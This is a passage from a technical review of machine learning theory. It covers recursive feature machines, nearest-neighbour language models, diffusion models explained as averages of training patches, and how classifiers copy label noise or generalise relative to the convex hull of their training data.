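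where $\mu_i$ is the strength of the $i$-th pattern in the kernel and $z$ is the penalty. The number $m$ is roughly the number of patterns stronger than the penalty, which are the ones the machine effectively fits. Suppose a machine fits 500 patterns to 1,000 examples and has a training error of 0.05. The estimated test error is 0.05/0.25, or 0.2. A kernel that gets the same training error with 100 patterns has an estimate of only 0.06.

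In experiments with 1,000 training examples, the directly trained kernel had a lower test error than both the network and its after-kernel. The tasks were a synthetic target that depends on one hidden direction, telling handwritten 7s from 9s, and a physics data set on the Higgs boson. These are small problems, and Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that kernel machines, unlike networks, can't scale efficiently to larger training sets. The method also still needs a network to define the kernel, so it removes the network's final prediction but keeps the learning of similarity.

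### Recursive feature machines

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, showed how to learn a similarity measure with no network at all. A later version appeared in *Science* in 2024. Their recursive feature machine uses a distance with adjustable weights,

$$\|x-z\|_M^2=(x-z)^\top M\,(x-z),$$

where $M$ is a square table of numbers with one row and one column for each input coordinate. The algorithm has five steps:

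1. Set $M$ to the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance.
2. Fit a kernel machine $f$ to the training labels, with a kernel that depends on this distance.
3. At each training example $x_i$, compute the gradient $\nabla f(x_i)$, which lists how fast the prediction changes along each input coordinate.
4. Replace $M$ with the average outer product of these gradients, $\frac1n\sum_i\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top$.
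5. Return to step 2 and repeat for a set number of rounds.

For a gradient $(g_1,g_2)$, the outer product is the two-by-two table with $g_1^2$ and $g_2^2$ on the diagonal and $g_1g_2$ in the other two entries. After this table is averaged over the data, the diagonal shows how strongly each coordinate affects the prediction. The other entries show whether the two coordinates act together, which lets the method pick out slanted directions such as $x_1+x_2$.

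A small example shows one round. Four training examples sit at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each label equals the first coordinate, so the second is irrelevant. With the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x-z\|_M^2/2}$, solving the equations gives each example a coefficient of 1.02 times its label. At (1, 1), the fitted function has a slope of 0.31 along the first coordinate and −0.24 along the second. The slope along the irrelevant coordinate isn't zero because the prediction fades towards zero away from the data. The slopes have the same sizes at the other corners, but their signs vary, so the off-diagonal entries cancel in the average:

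$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.098&0\\0&0.057\end{pmatrix}.$$

The relevant coordinate now has 1.7 times the weight of the irrelevant one. A second round separates them much more clearly, with weights of 0.82 and 0.003, a ratio of about 285. For the new input (1, 3), where the correct answer is 1, the kernel machine predicts 0.12 with ordinary distance, 0.81 with the weights from one round and 0.99 with the weights from two. Most of the gain in the first round comes from both weights shrinking, which widens the kernel, since equal weights of the same average size would give 0.75.

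Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on 121 tabular data sets. The table below lists their average accuracies alongside those that Schwab and colleagues later reported for the same data sets.

| Method | Where the similarity comes from | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel machine with a directly trained tangent kernel | Learned | 85.45 |
| Recursive feature machine | Learned | 85.37 |
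| Kernel machine with the after-kernel | Learned | 85.13 |
| Kernel machine with the Laplace kernel | Raw distance | 83.76 |
| Kernel machine with the NTK | Architecture | 82.70 |
| Random forest | Learned | 81.96 |
| Fully connected network | Learned | 79.37 |

The recursive feature machine starts from the Laplace kernel, so the difference between those two rows is the effect of learning features. Learning raised accuracy by 1.6 points, which removed about a tenth of the errors, and the gain was generally larger on larger data sets. The fixed Laplace kernel was already more than four points ahead of the networks, so most of the recursive feature machine's lead over them on these tables is due to the kernel machine and not to the learned features. The order of the top three rows means little, because Schwab and colleagues reported the best test accuracy over a grid of settings for their two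 methods, which inflates the scores of both.

Learning a representation helps far more when few of the inputs matter. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a kernel machine on 553 pictures of aeroplanes and trucks, each with a small star in one corner whose colour indicated the class. The machine fitted every training picture from the start, but at first it classified only 55.8% of test pictures correctly. After several rounds, $M$ concentrated on the star's pixels and test accuracy reached 100%. The method finds whatever features predict the label, even if they are unrelated to the objects pictured.

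Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, tested the method on sparse parities with 50 bits. It learned the product of four unknown bits from 50,000 examples, and $M$ singled out the right four. The recursive feature machine starts out as a kernel machine that treats all bits alike. By the counting argument for parities, such a machine could capture on average at most 22% of this kind of target from that many examples.

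The theory is less developed than the experiments. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear version with a target matrix of dimension $d$. It proves that with $n$ examples the learned matrix stays close, in every round, to the one that unlimited data would give. The error shrinks as $\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times as much data halves it.

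### Modular arithmetic and symmetric training sets

Modular addition is a harder test, because averages and fixed-kernel machines fail on the raw encoding. Neil Mallinar and colleagues showed in 2025 that the recursive feature machine can solve it. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, repeated the experiment with modulus $p=61$. They trained the machine on a random half of all pairs and reached 100% accuracy on the other half. The machine also groks, although it uses no neural network or gradient descent. This supports the view that slow feature learning can cause the delay before generalisation.

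The learned $M$ consists of circulant blocks, where each row is the row above shifted by one place. A circulant matrix acts separately on each periodic wave, such as $\cos(2\pi ka/p)$. According to *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), Mallinar and colleagues proved that these features carry out a Fourier calculation like the one that Nanda and colleagues found inside a transformer. Two different learning methods thus produce similar features for this task.

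Tomàs and colleagues also found training sets on which the method fails completely. They held out the 61 pairs of the form $(a,a)$ and trained on the other 3,660, more than 98% of the table. Accuracy on the held-out pairs was 0%. When they moved one random pair from the training set to the test set, accuracy with a Gaussian kernel rose to 98%.

The cause is symmetry. Swapping the two numbers, $(a,b)\to(b,a)$, changes neither the sum nor a training set that contains every pair except the $(a,a)$ ones. The starting $M$ treats both positions alike, so the fitted function does too, and so does the next $M$. More rounds therefore can't break the symmetry, but removing one pair from the training set without its mirror image does. Tomàs and colleagues found that removing pairs together with their mirror images didn't help, however many they removed. The symmetry explains why the method stays stuck,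 but the evidence that its answers are then wrong comes from experiments.

The same effect explains why the method fails when only one pair is missing. Modular addition has other symmetries of the form $(a,b)\to(b-k,a+k)$, and exactly one of these reflections leaves any given pair unchanged. For (2, 3) this is the reflection with $k=1$, so a training set missing only (2, 3) is symmetric under it.

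Random training sets are almost never symmetric, so this failure rarely matters in practice. Imperfect data are a more common problem. Pasternak (2025) found in *K-Inverse-RFM* that recursive feature machines fall well behind networks on arithmetic tasks when some labels are wrong, when some kinds of input are much more common than others, or when numbers have a complicated encoding. Transforming the training labels closed some or all of the gap. On tabular data, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) found in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* that a modified recursive feature machine withstands adversarial changes to its inputs better than the original.

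### Whether networks use the same formula

Radhakrishnan and colleagues based step 4 of their algorithm on a conjecture. They proposed that, throughout training, $W^\top W$ is proportional to the average outer product of the network's gradients with respect to a layer's input, where $W$ is that layer's weight matrix. In networks with five hidden layers trained on the 121 tables, the median correlation between these two matrices was above 0.85. They also proved the conjecture in some special cases.

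Boix-Adsera and colleagues, who include Belkin, one of the conjecture's original proponents, derived a different formula. Suppose that training uses weight decay of strength $\lambda$ and has converged. The gradient of the total loss with respect to $W$ is then zero. With $h_i$ for the layer's input on example $i$ and $\ell_i$ for the loss on that example,

$$\lambda W+\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial (Wh_i)}\,h_i^\top=0 .$$

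Multiplying by $W^\top$ and rearranging gives

$$W^\top W=-\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i(\nabla_{h}\ell_i)\,h_i^\top .$$

This follows from calculus alone, so it must hold wherever training has converged, but the conjecture may not. Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a case with four inputs and the target $0.02\,x_1x_2+x_3x_4$, in which almost every example is (1, 1, 0, 0). The target changes only with $x_1$ and $x_2$ at that point, so the average gradient product gives almost no weight to the other two inputs. But to fit the rare remaining examples, the network must also represent $x_3x_4$, which takes much larger weights. In the trained network, the similarity between $W^\top W$ and the average gradient product was below 0.07, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.994 for the new formula.

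The conjecture also requires choosing an exponent. For a deep linear network with $L$ layers, the average gradient product has to be raised to the power $1/L$ to match the weights. The new formula needs no such exponent, but it requires weight decay and gives little information about the features until training has nearly finished.

Replacing step 4 with an update based on the new formula barely changed the algorithm's performance. On 120 of the tables, average accuracy was 85.22% with the new update and 85.10% with the original, compared with 83.71% for the Laplace kernel without learning. Both versions also learned sparse parities and modular addition. The recursive feature machine is therefore still good evidence that a kernel machine can learn features, but weaker evidence about how networks do so.

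### Nearest-neighbour language models

Language models predict the next word of a text, and Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues gave one a nearest-neighbour memory in *Generalization through Memorization* (2020). They ran a trained transformer over its training text and stored its internal vector at every position, together with the word that came next. To predict a new word, their method finds the 1,024 stored vectors closest to the current one. Each votes for the word stored with it, with a weight that falls exponentially with distance. The method then mixes this vote with the network's own prediction:

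$$p(\text{word})=\lambda\,p_{\text{neighbours}}(\text{word})+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{network}}(\text{word}).$$

If the network gives the correct word a probability of 0.1, the neighbours give it 0.6 and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the mixture gives it 0.225. On Wikipedia articles, with 103 million stored positions, the method lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 with no further training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

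The memory helped more on text unlike the training data. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books, which fell to 20.47 when the memory contained text from books. A model trained on books reached 11.89. So the learned similarity carried over to a new kind of text, but looking up examples did not fully replace training on them.

Shufan Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that the average improvement came from a minority of words in the Wikipedia test, for which the neighbours made predictions much better, while predictions for most words became slightly worse. When the model wrote long passages itself, the two effects cancelled out and the text was no better. The neighbours also became less reliable as the model's own text grew longer. Also in 2023, Frank Xu, Uri Alon and Graham Neubig traced the gains partly to details such as how sharply the votes favour the closest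 neighbours, and used their findings to improve an ordinary language model without a store.

In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024), Shangyi Geng, Wenting Zhao and Alexander Rush found that adding nearest-neighbour retrieval to a language model helps on tasks that depend on recalling patterns but does poorly on questions that require combining several facts. The model still gave wrong answers when they ensured that it retrieved the right passages. A question that combines two facts may have no close match in the store even if both facts are there, so the retrieved neighbours may not help predict the right next word.

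Mitra's theorem can also apply to learned representations. Suppose someone trains a representation $\phi$ on other data and then applies wiNN to $\phi(x)$ instead of $x$. Under the theorem's conditions, the error approaches the lowest that any rule could reach from $\phi(x)$. This limit equals the Bayes error if $\phi$ keeps all the information in $x$ that is relevant to the label, but can exceed it if $\phi$ maps inputs with different labels to the same point. Averaging is therefore compatible with representation learning, but researchers still dispute whether it works well on natural data without a learned similarity measure.

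## Image generators compared with averages of training patches

Averaging works well on features from a trained network, but research on image generators has also found a case where it works on raw pixels. A formula with no trained weights can predict which picture certain trained networks will generate by averaging pixels from the training images.

### Why the exact solution only copies

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. To train one, researchers take an image $x$, scale its pixel values down by a factor $a$ between 0 and 1, and add random noise of variance $1-a^2$ to get a noisy image $y$. The network is trained to recover $x$ from $y$, and the loss is the squared difference between its output and $x$. Training covers every noise level. To generate a new image, the network estimates the clean image from the current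 noisy one, the sampler takes a small step towards that estimate, and the process repeats at lower and lower noise levels.

Denoising is therefore a regression problem, with noisy images as inputs and clean images as labels, and it has an exact solution. Given training images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the function with the lowest possible loss is

$$\hat x(y)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,x_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|y-a\,x_i\|^2}{2(1-a^2)}\right).$$

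This is a kernel smoother with a Gaussian kernel, and it compares whole images by pixel distance.

The denoiser that minimises the training loss, a weighted average of training images, is useless as a generator. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so squared distances are large and a small relative difference between two of them decides the weights. If $1-a^2$ is 0.5 and the squared distances to two training images are 1,500 and 1,510, the closer image gets about 22,000 times the weight of the other. Each step then moves the noisy image towards the closer one, which raises that image's weight further, until the result is an exact copy. Kamb and Ganguli (2025) point out in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that a diffusion model can only produce something original if it fails to reach the minimum of its training loss.

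wiNN fits every label exactly, and the resulting harm disappears as data accumulate, whereas a generator that reaches the lowest training loss only reproduces its training images. Maillard and Goldt (2026) draw the same contrast in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*. More data would eventually help the generator, but Kamb and Ganguli note that the number of images needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

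### Comparing patches instead of whole images

Kamb and Ganguli asked what the best denoiser would be under two restrictions that convolutional networks face, spatial locality and shift symmetry. Spatial locality means that each output pixel depends only on a small patch of the noisy image around it, which differs from the closeness between whole inputs that wiNN relies on. Shift symmetry means that the same rule applies at every position.

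The best denoiser under both restrictions is again a weighted average, but of patches. Let $y_{[j]}$ be the patch of the noisy image centred on pixel $j$, let $P$ be the set of all training patches of that size from every position in every image, and let $c(p)$ be the central pixel of patch $p$. The estimate for pixel $j$ is

$$\hat x_j=\frac{\sum_{p\in P} w_j(p)\,c(p)}{\sum_{p\in P} w_j(p)},\qquad w_j(p)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|y_{[j]}-a\,p\|^2}{2(1-a^2)}\right).$$

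Both restrictions make averaging easier. A 5-by-5 colour patch has 75 values to match instead of a full image's 3,072, and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images contain about 51 million patches. Distant parts of the picture can follow different training images, so the result is a mosaic rather than a copy. Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the process converges, every pixel in the finished image equals the central pixel of the training patch closest to the patch around it. The last step is therefore one-nearest-neighbour prediction on patches.

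Their simplest example has a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. Let black be −1 and white be 1, and let the patches be 3 by 3 pixels. There are only two kinds of training patch, so the formula reduces to

$$\hat x_j=\tanh\!\left(\frac{a\,S_j}{1-a^2}\right),$$

where $S_j$ is the sum of the nine noisy pixel values around pixel $j$. Suppose this sum is 0.5, slightly on the white side. At $a^2=0.5$ the white patch gets 80% of the weight and the estimate is 0.61. At $a^2=0.9$, when less noise remains, the same sum gives the white patch 99.99% of the weight. Each pixel therefore ends up with the majority colour of its own neighbourhood.

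With whole images, $S_j$ would be the sum over the entire picture and therefore the same for every pixel, so the only possible results would be all black and all white. With patches, the result can be any picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the 3×3 patch centred on it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition. An image 32 pixels wide whose left and right edges join has about 4.9 million such stripe patterns, and other kinds of picture are also possible.

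### Predicting individual images

To test the formula, Kamb and Ganguli trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothes, CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces from the CelebA data set at 32 by 32 pixels. Some were ResNets and others were U-Nets, which shrink an image in stages and then enlarge it. They gave the formula and each network the same starting noise and compared the two images.

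The formula's only adjustable quantity is the patch width, which Kamb and Ganguli calibrated to the trained network at each noise level. The best width is large at the start of generation and falls below about five pixels in the last stages, so the network determines the overall layout before the details.

The measure of the match was $r^2$, the share of the variation in one image's pixel values that the other accounts for. For the best-predicted network on each data set, the median was between 0.94 and 0.96, and no standard ResNet or U-Net had a median below 0.89. On CelebA faces, the U-Net matched a version of the formula that compares only patches from the same position, with a median of 0.90. A U-Net's output at each pixel can depend on the whole image, including its edges, and so on the pixel's position. Position is informative in CelebA because the faces have their eyes and mouths in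 similar places.

The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. When a pixel's estimate depends only on an area less than five pixels wide, nothing coordinates the number of legs across the picture. Part of the formula's success is therefore in predicting the mistakes of weak generators.

Many image generators also use attention, which lets every part of a picture depend on every other part. On 100 images from a publicly available U-Net with attention, trained on CIFAR-10, the formula's median $r^2$ was 0.77. Averaging whole training images scored 0.48 on the same images, so some of the match can be achieved without using patches. In the largest group of cases, the network appeared to turn the formula's incoherent mosaic into a recognisable object.

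*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, published at the same conference, proposed similar averages of local denoisers and reported that they matched networks more closely than previous methods did.

### Adaptive features, data statistics or architecture

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, explained differently why diffusion models generalise. They trained two U-Nets on separate sets of faces and started both from the same noise. With up to 100 training images each, the networks returned copies of their own training images. With 100,000 each, they produced nearly identical faces that resembled no image in either training set.

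Kadkhodaie and colleagues explain this by the way a trained network cleans an image. Near a given noisy image $y$, the network behaves approximately as

$$\text{output}=\sum_k s_k\,b_k\,u_k,\qquad b_k=u_k^\top y .$$

The denoiser breaks the image into patterns $u_k$, measures the strength $b_k$ of each in the noisy image, and multiplies it by a factor $s_k$ between 0 and 1. When the noise has variance 1, the ideal factor is 0.9 for a pattern whose true strength is 3 and 0.08 for one whose true strength is 0.3. This removes most of the noise if a few patterns make up most of the image. Both the patterns and the factors depend on the input image. The patterns are waves that run along its contours and across its smooth regions.

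The waves appear even when they make denoising worse. Images of a disc that varies only in position, size and brightness have five directions of variation, and the best denoiser for small noise would keep only those. The network also kept waves along the disc's edge and in the background, which left noise in the result. So the network's bias toward such patterns comes at least partly from the architecture or the training procedure. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also shuffled the pixels of every face in the same way, and the network did substantially worse on these than on ordinary faces.

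Two later results make agreement between networks weaker evidence that they have learned good features. In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) found that patch averages built from two separate data sets also produce nearly identical images, which resemble the networks' images, so agreement doesn't require learned features. Maillard and Goldt showed that two models can agree while both miss the most important factor in the data. They studied linear generators and data with variance 1 in every direction except one, where it is $1+\beta$. The models find the special direction only when the number of examples exceeds the number of dimensions divided by $\beta^2$. With 1,000 dimensions and $\beta=0.5$, the threshold is 4,000 examples. At 3,900, two models trained on separate data already produce outputs with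 a cosine similarity above 0.9, though neither has found the direction. They report that agreement and learning the important factors are also distinct in convolutional denoisers trained on real images.

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, accept that diffusion models are spatially local, but attribute this to the statistics of the images rather than to convolution. They found that the best linear denoiser, which estimates each pixel as a weighted sum of the noisy pixels, also relies mostly on nearby pixels. The area it uses shrinks as the noise falls, because neighbours add less information when a pixel's own value is more reliable. For example, suppose two pixels each have variance 1 and the correlation between them is 0.9. With noise of variance 1, the best linear estimate of the first pixel gives weight 0.37 to its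 own noisy value and 0.28 to its neighbour's. With noise of variance 0.01, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04.

Lukoianov and colleagues used this linear denoiser, instead of a square patch, to decide which pixels to compare, and the resulting formula matched a trained network better than earlier ones. On specialised data sets the relevant areas looked very different, as expected if they come from correlations between pixels. But Kadkhodaie and colleagues' shuffled faces are evidence against the idea that the architecture merely picks up patterns in the data. Shuffling moves the correlations without destroying them, so a rule derived from them could adapt, yet the convolutional network did much worse.

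Levine and Weiss (2026) argue in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* that neither spatial locality nor data statistics is enough. They trained variants of one U-Net on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and started each from the same noise.

| Change to the U-Net | Generated images |
|---|---|
| None (three pooling layers) | New, fairly realistic faces |
| Four pooling layers, so each output pixel depends on a larger area | Mostly copies of training images |
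| Two pooling layers, so each output pixel depends on a smaller area | Highly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Edges that wrap round | Faces that ignore position in the picture |

The data were the same every time, so data statistics alone cannot explain the differences. The last two variants have the same field of view as the standard network, so its size cannot explain all the differences either. But patch averaging explains most of the results in the table. Larger patches lead to copying and smaller ones to incoherence, and Kamb and Ganguli had already found that wrapping the edges removes information about position. The blur from fewer channels is the only result their formula does not explain. The evidence is also limited to sample images from networks trained on very little data.

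Levine and Weiss also derive what some simpler denoisers generate. A linear denoiser, for example, always produces samples from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data, whatever else the data contain. Different architectures thus fail to reach the copying solution in different ways, and only some of these failures produce realistic pictures. In *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*, Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2026) report a similar dependence in transformers. They trained the same transformer on points from a sphere in two different subspaces of a 256-dimensional space, and the quality of its samples consistently depended on the subspace. They predict such differences from the network's outputs before training, and mention earlier work suggesting that the explanation based on contour-following waves may not extend to transformers.

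### How large a patch can be before it copies

Hunt and colleagues worked out when a patch average copies and when it generalises. Identifying one of 50,000 training images takes about 15.6 bits of information (log₂ 50,000). If a noisy patch carries more information than this about its source image, only one training image fits it, and the average returns that image's pixel. If it carries less, several images fit and the average blends them. Larger patches carry more information and noisier ones carry less, so the largest patch that avoids copying shrinks as the noise falls. Hunt and colleagues confirmed the position of this boundary on data sets including CIFAR-10 and CelebA.

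The best patch size is generally close to the boundary. In one test, the formula removed noise best with 7-pixel patches. With 5-pixel patches it did poorly on both training and new images, and with 15-pixel patches it restored a training image perfectly but failed on a new one.

The usable patch grows only slowly with more data. At high noise its width grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of images, so going from 50,000 images to five million widens it by about 19%. Larger pictures need fewer extra images than one might expect, because natural images look statistically similar at different scales. Hunt and colleagues estimate that the logarithm of the required number of images grows as the picture's width raised to a power between 0.1 and 0.3. If 50,000 images were just enough at 32 pixels, pictures 256 pixels wide would need between about 600,000 and 600 million. Even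 the upper figure is far below the $10^{14}$ examples that averaging over whole ImageNet images would need at the lowest estimate of their dimension.

The formula also predicts the outputs of more powerful networks than Kamb and Ganguli had tested, most accurately early in training. Hunt and colleagues trained diffusion transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and U-Nets with attention on four data sets. The median $r^2$ between the formula and the networks peaked at between 0.85 and 0.93 after 10 to 30 passes through the data, then slowly declined as the networks moved away from patch averaging. The $r^2$ values don't show whether this later change improves the pictures. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out other effects of architecture and training, such as a preference for linear functions.

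### Images made of a few discrete values

Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, extended the argument to models whose pixels take one of $K$ fixed values. Here noise replaces a pixel's value at random, and the distance between two patches is the number of pixels at which they differ. If a pixel escapes the noise with probability $\alpha$, each mismatch divides a training patch's weight by

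$$1+\frac{\alpha K}{1-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ this factor is 3 for two-valued pixels and 9 for eight-valued ones.

The formula matches the network better when the training patches cover more of the possible patches. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel taking one of eight values and 5,000 training images, the formula and a convolutional network agreed on the most likely value for 92% of pixels with 3-pixel patches, 89% with 5-pixel patches and 82% with 7-pixel patches. Those 5,000 images contain about five million patches, but there are 134 million possible 3-by-3 patches and about $4\times10^{22}$ possible 5-by-5 ones. Agreement improved with more training images.

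The theory works less well for masked diffusion, in which noise hides a pixel completely and leaves the visible ones exact. The loss-minimising average then uses only training patches that match every visible pixel, so it is undefined when none match, although trained networks still make predictions. Bechara and colleagues therefore allowed mismatches, with a penalty fitted to each network. With eight pixel values and 5-pixel patches, this reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between formula and network, which is zero for identical predictions, from 4.20 to 0.11. Exact matching was slightly better only for digits with the smallest patches. Because the theory doesn't determine the penalty, this result shows that an average can describe the network, but the modified formula predicts less than the original.

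### Which similarity measure the formulas use

Patch formulas average raw pixel values, but they don't rely on the raw distance between whole images that Mitra's theorem uses, because that distance produces only copies of the training images. Their similarity measure is built in, like that of a convolutional kernel. The square patches and shift symmetry come from the design of convolutional networks, and Kamb and Ganguli took the patch width from measurements of trained networks. Lukoianov and colleagues use correlations in the training images to choose the relevant pixels, which is a simple way of learning a similarity measure from data.

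Learning more of the measure improves the match. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, showed that the earlier formulas are special cases of one family, in which a weight $q_m$ says how much pixel $m$ counts in the distance:

$$\sum_m q_m\,(y_m-a\,p_m)^2 .$$

Earlier formulas set each weight to 0 or 1. Niedoba and colleagues fitted the weights to a trained network on CIFAR-10, which reduced the error of all three formulas they tested. The error fell most at intermediate noise levels, where the formulas had been least accurate, and for square patches, whose design depends least on data. The resulting weighted distance is the same as that of the recursive feature machine with a diagonal matrix $M$, except that the weights come from imitating a network rather than from the labels. Adding mirrored and synthetic training images improved the match further.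 The full method came closer than any earlier formula to the images that networks generate from CIFAR-10 and from 64-by-64 photographs of human and animal faces.

Transformers also seem to adapt the comparison to each picture. Kang, Chen and Cheng (2026), in *How Do DiTs Denoise?*, limited trained transformers to selected patches of the noisy image and measured how much worse they removed noise. The images were faces at 128 by 128 pixels and ImageNet photographs at 256 by 256. At low noise, the transformers did best with the patches that a network's attention weighted most heavily for that particular picture. They did worse with patches chosen by spatial distance, pixel correlations or the other fixed rules, which select the same positions in every picture. At high noise, the closest patches worked as well as those chosen by attention, or better.

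The useful patches selected by a transformer with 131 million parameters also worked for one with 459 million. Kang and colleagues conclude that choosing patches by a fixed rule and then averaging training images is a restrictive description of a trained transformer, which has no access to those images when it generates.

Kamb, Hunt, Niedoba and their colleagues predicted individual generated images of at most 64 by 64 pixels, made without text prompts. Their results are good evidence that small convolutional generators, and larger networks early in training, need no learned features to produce the images they do. Large generators that follow text prompts are harder to explain by averaging raw input. They typically use attention and generate images in a compressed space learned by another network, so even a patch average that matched them perfectly in that space would be averaging learned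 features.

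## Classifiers and language models compared with nearest-neighbour rules

No known formula predicts the individual answers of a classifier or a language model as well as patch averages predict small generated images. But local averaging could still be detected, because a model that relied on it would repeat wrong labels near mislabelled training examples, do well close to the training data and fail far from it.

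### Copied label noise

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) used CIFAR-10 to look for copied labels. They labelled its 50,000 training photographs "animal" or "object", but gave each cat photograph a 30% chance of being wrongly labelled "object". A tenth of the photographs show cats, so about 3% of the labels were wrong. They trained a WideResNet, a standard convolutional network, until it fitted every label. On new photographs, the network classified roughly 30% of the cats as objects, and its accuracy on other animals barely fell.

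A one-nearest-neighbour rule would do the same if its similarity measure made a cat's nearest neighbour another cat. It would copy the neighbour's label, which is wrong 30% of the time. The best possible rule would label every cat an animal, because most cats have that label.

wiNN would mostly avoid copying the noise. If all the neighbours of a new cat are cats, a plain vote of 21 neighbours goes wrong only 2.6% of the time, and this figure shrinks towards zero as the number of neighbours grows. wiNN's unequal weights raise the figure somewhat but don't stop it shrinking. The experiment therefore counts against Mitra's claim that deep networks succeed through the same phenomenon as wiNN. wiNN fits the noise and averages it away, whereas the network fits the noise and repeats it on new photographs. Nakkiran and Bansal don't expect interpolating networks to approach the best possible classifier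 even if the network and the data set grow together.

This matters less on clean data, because the one-nearest-neighbour rule's limiting error is close to zero when almost no labels are wrong. Networks could therefore do well on clean image collections by behaving like that rule, without averaging out noise.

The copying depends on which groups of inputs the network can recognise. Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that if a method could learn to sort inputs into certain groups, its answers within each group will have about the same proportions as the training labels in that group. AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, names the right class for only 56.5% of photographs but separates dogs from everything else with 98.4% accuracy. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs in ImageNet, and AlexNet calls 20.9% of the dogs terriers, though it is often wrong about which dogs are terriers.

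A fully connected network didn't reproduce the result for cats because it can't tell cats from dogs well enough. Raw pixel distance, which does poorly on CIFAR-10, would fail for the same reason. If the WideResNet resembles a nearest-neighbour rule, the distance it uses must come from its architecture and training. Its training labels didn't identify cats, yet it must treat cats as similar to one another for the errors to remain confined to them.

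Nakkiran and Bansal proved their conjecture for the one-nearest-neighbour rule with any distance measure, as long as the nearest neighbours of random new inputs are distributed like random inputs. In experiments, kernel machines and decision trees that fit every label also copied the noise. Methods that average (the $k$-nearest-neighbour rule, random forests and groups of networks that vote together) did not copy the noise and came much closer to the best possible classifier. So did kernel machines with a penalty, which did not fit the noise.

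They also found that two networks trained on separate data agree with each other about as often as either is right. If each is 50% accurate on a ten-class task, they give the same answer on about half of new inputs. This would be expected if a network's answer behaves like a random draw from the labels that similar inputs carry. The true label is also such a draw, so a network should match another network's answer about as often as it matches the true label. However, this holds only on average, and how often two networks agree on a particular photograph doesn't reliably show how likely they are to be right about it.

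### Inside the training data or close to it

One way to investigate whether networks depend on nearby examples is to check whether new inputs fall between the training examples, inside their convex hull. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages with no negative weights. On a flat page, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that new inputs almost never lie inside the hull once the data have more than about 100 dimensions. (They call a prediction inside the hull "interpolation" and one outside it "extrapolation", which has nothing to do with whether a method fits its training labels.) They cite a theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi about points spread evenly through a ball of dimension $d$. In high dimension, a new point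 is likely to lie inside the hull only if the number of examples exceeds about

$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}.$$

For $d=100$ this is about 11 trillion.

Low intrinsic dimension alone doesn't keep the number of examples needed small. Balestriero and colleagues sampled points from a bent line, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1, and the number of examples needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions through which the line bends. It stopped growing only when the data lay in a flat subspace of fixed dimension.

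Learned representations didn't solve the problem either. Balestriero and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, chose some of its 512 features at random and measured how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Data set | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

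Since networks do well on these data sets, being inside the hull can't be a condition for good predictions. But this is little evidence about nearest-neighbour rules, which need training examples that are close to a new point but don't have to surround it. Suppose 100 training points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Any new point on the circle lies outside their hull, which is a polygon with its corners on the circle. Yet the new point is never more than about 0.03 from a training point, and averaging over nearby training points works well.

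Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the hull should be measured in the few dimensions that a network's features use. He trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 units in its last hidden layer. He then trained an autoencoder, a second network that passes those 128 numbers through a narrow layer and is trained to reconstruct them. When the narrow layer had eight units, or sometimes only four, the original network classified images from the reconstructed numbers about as well as before. In this compressed space, the great majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images, compared with about half when the narrow layer had 16 units.

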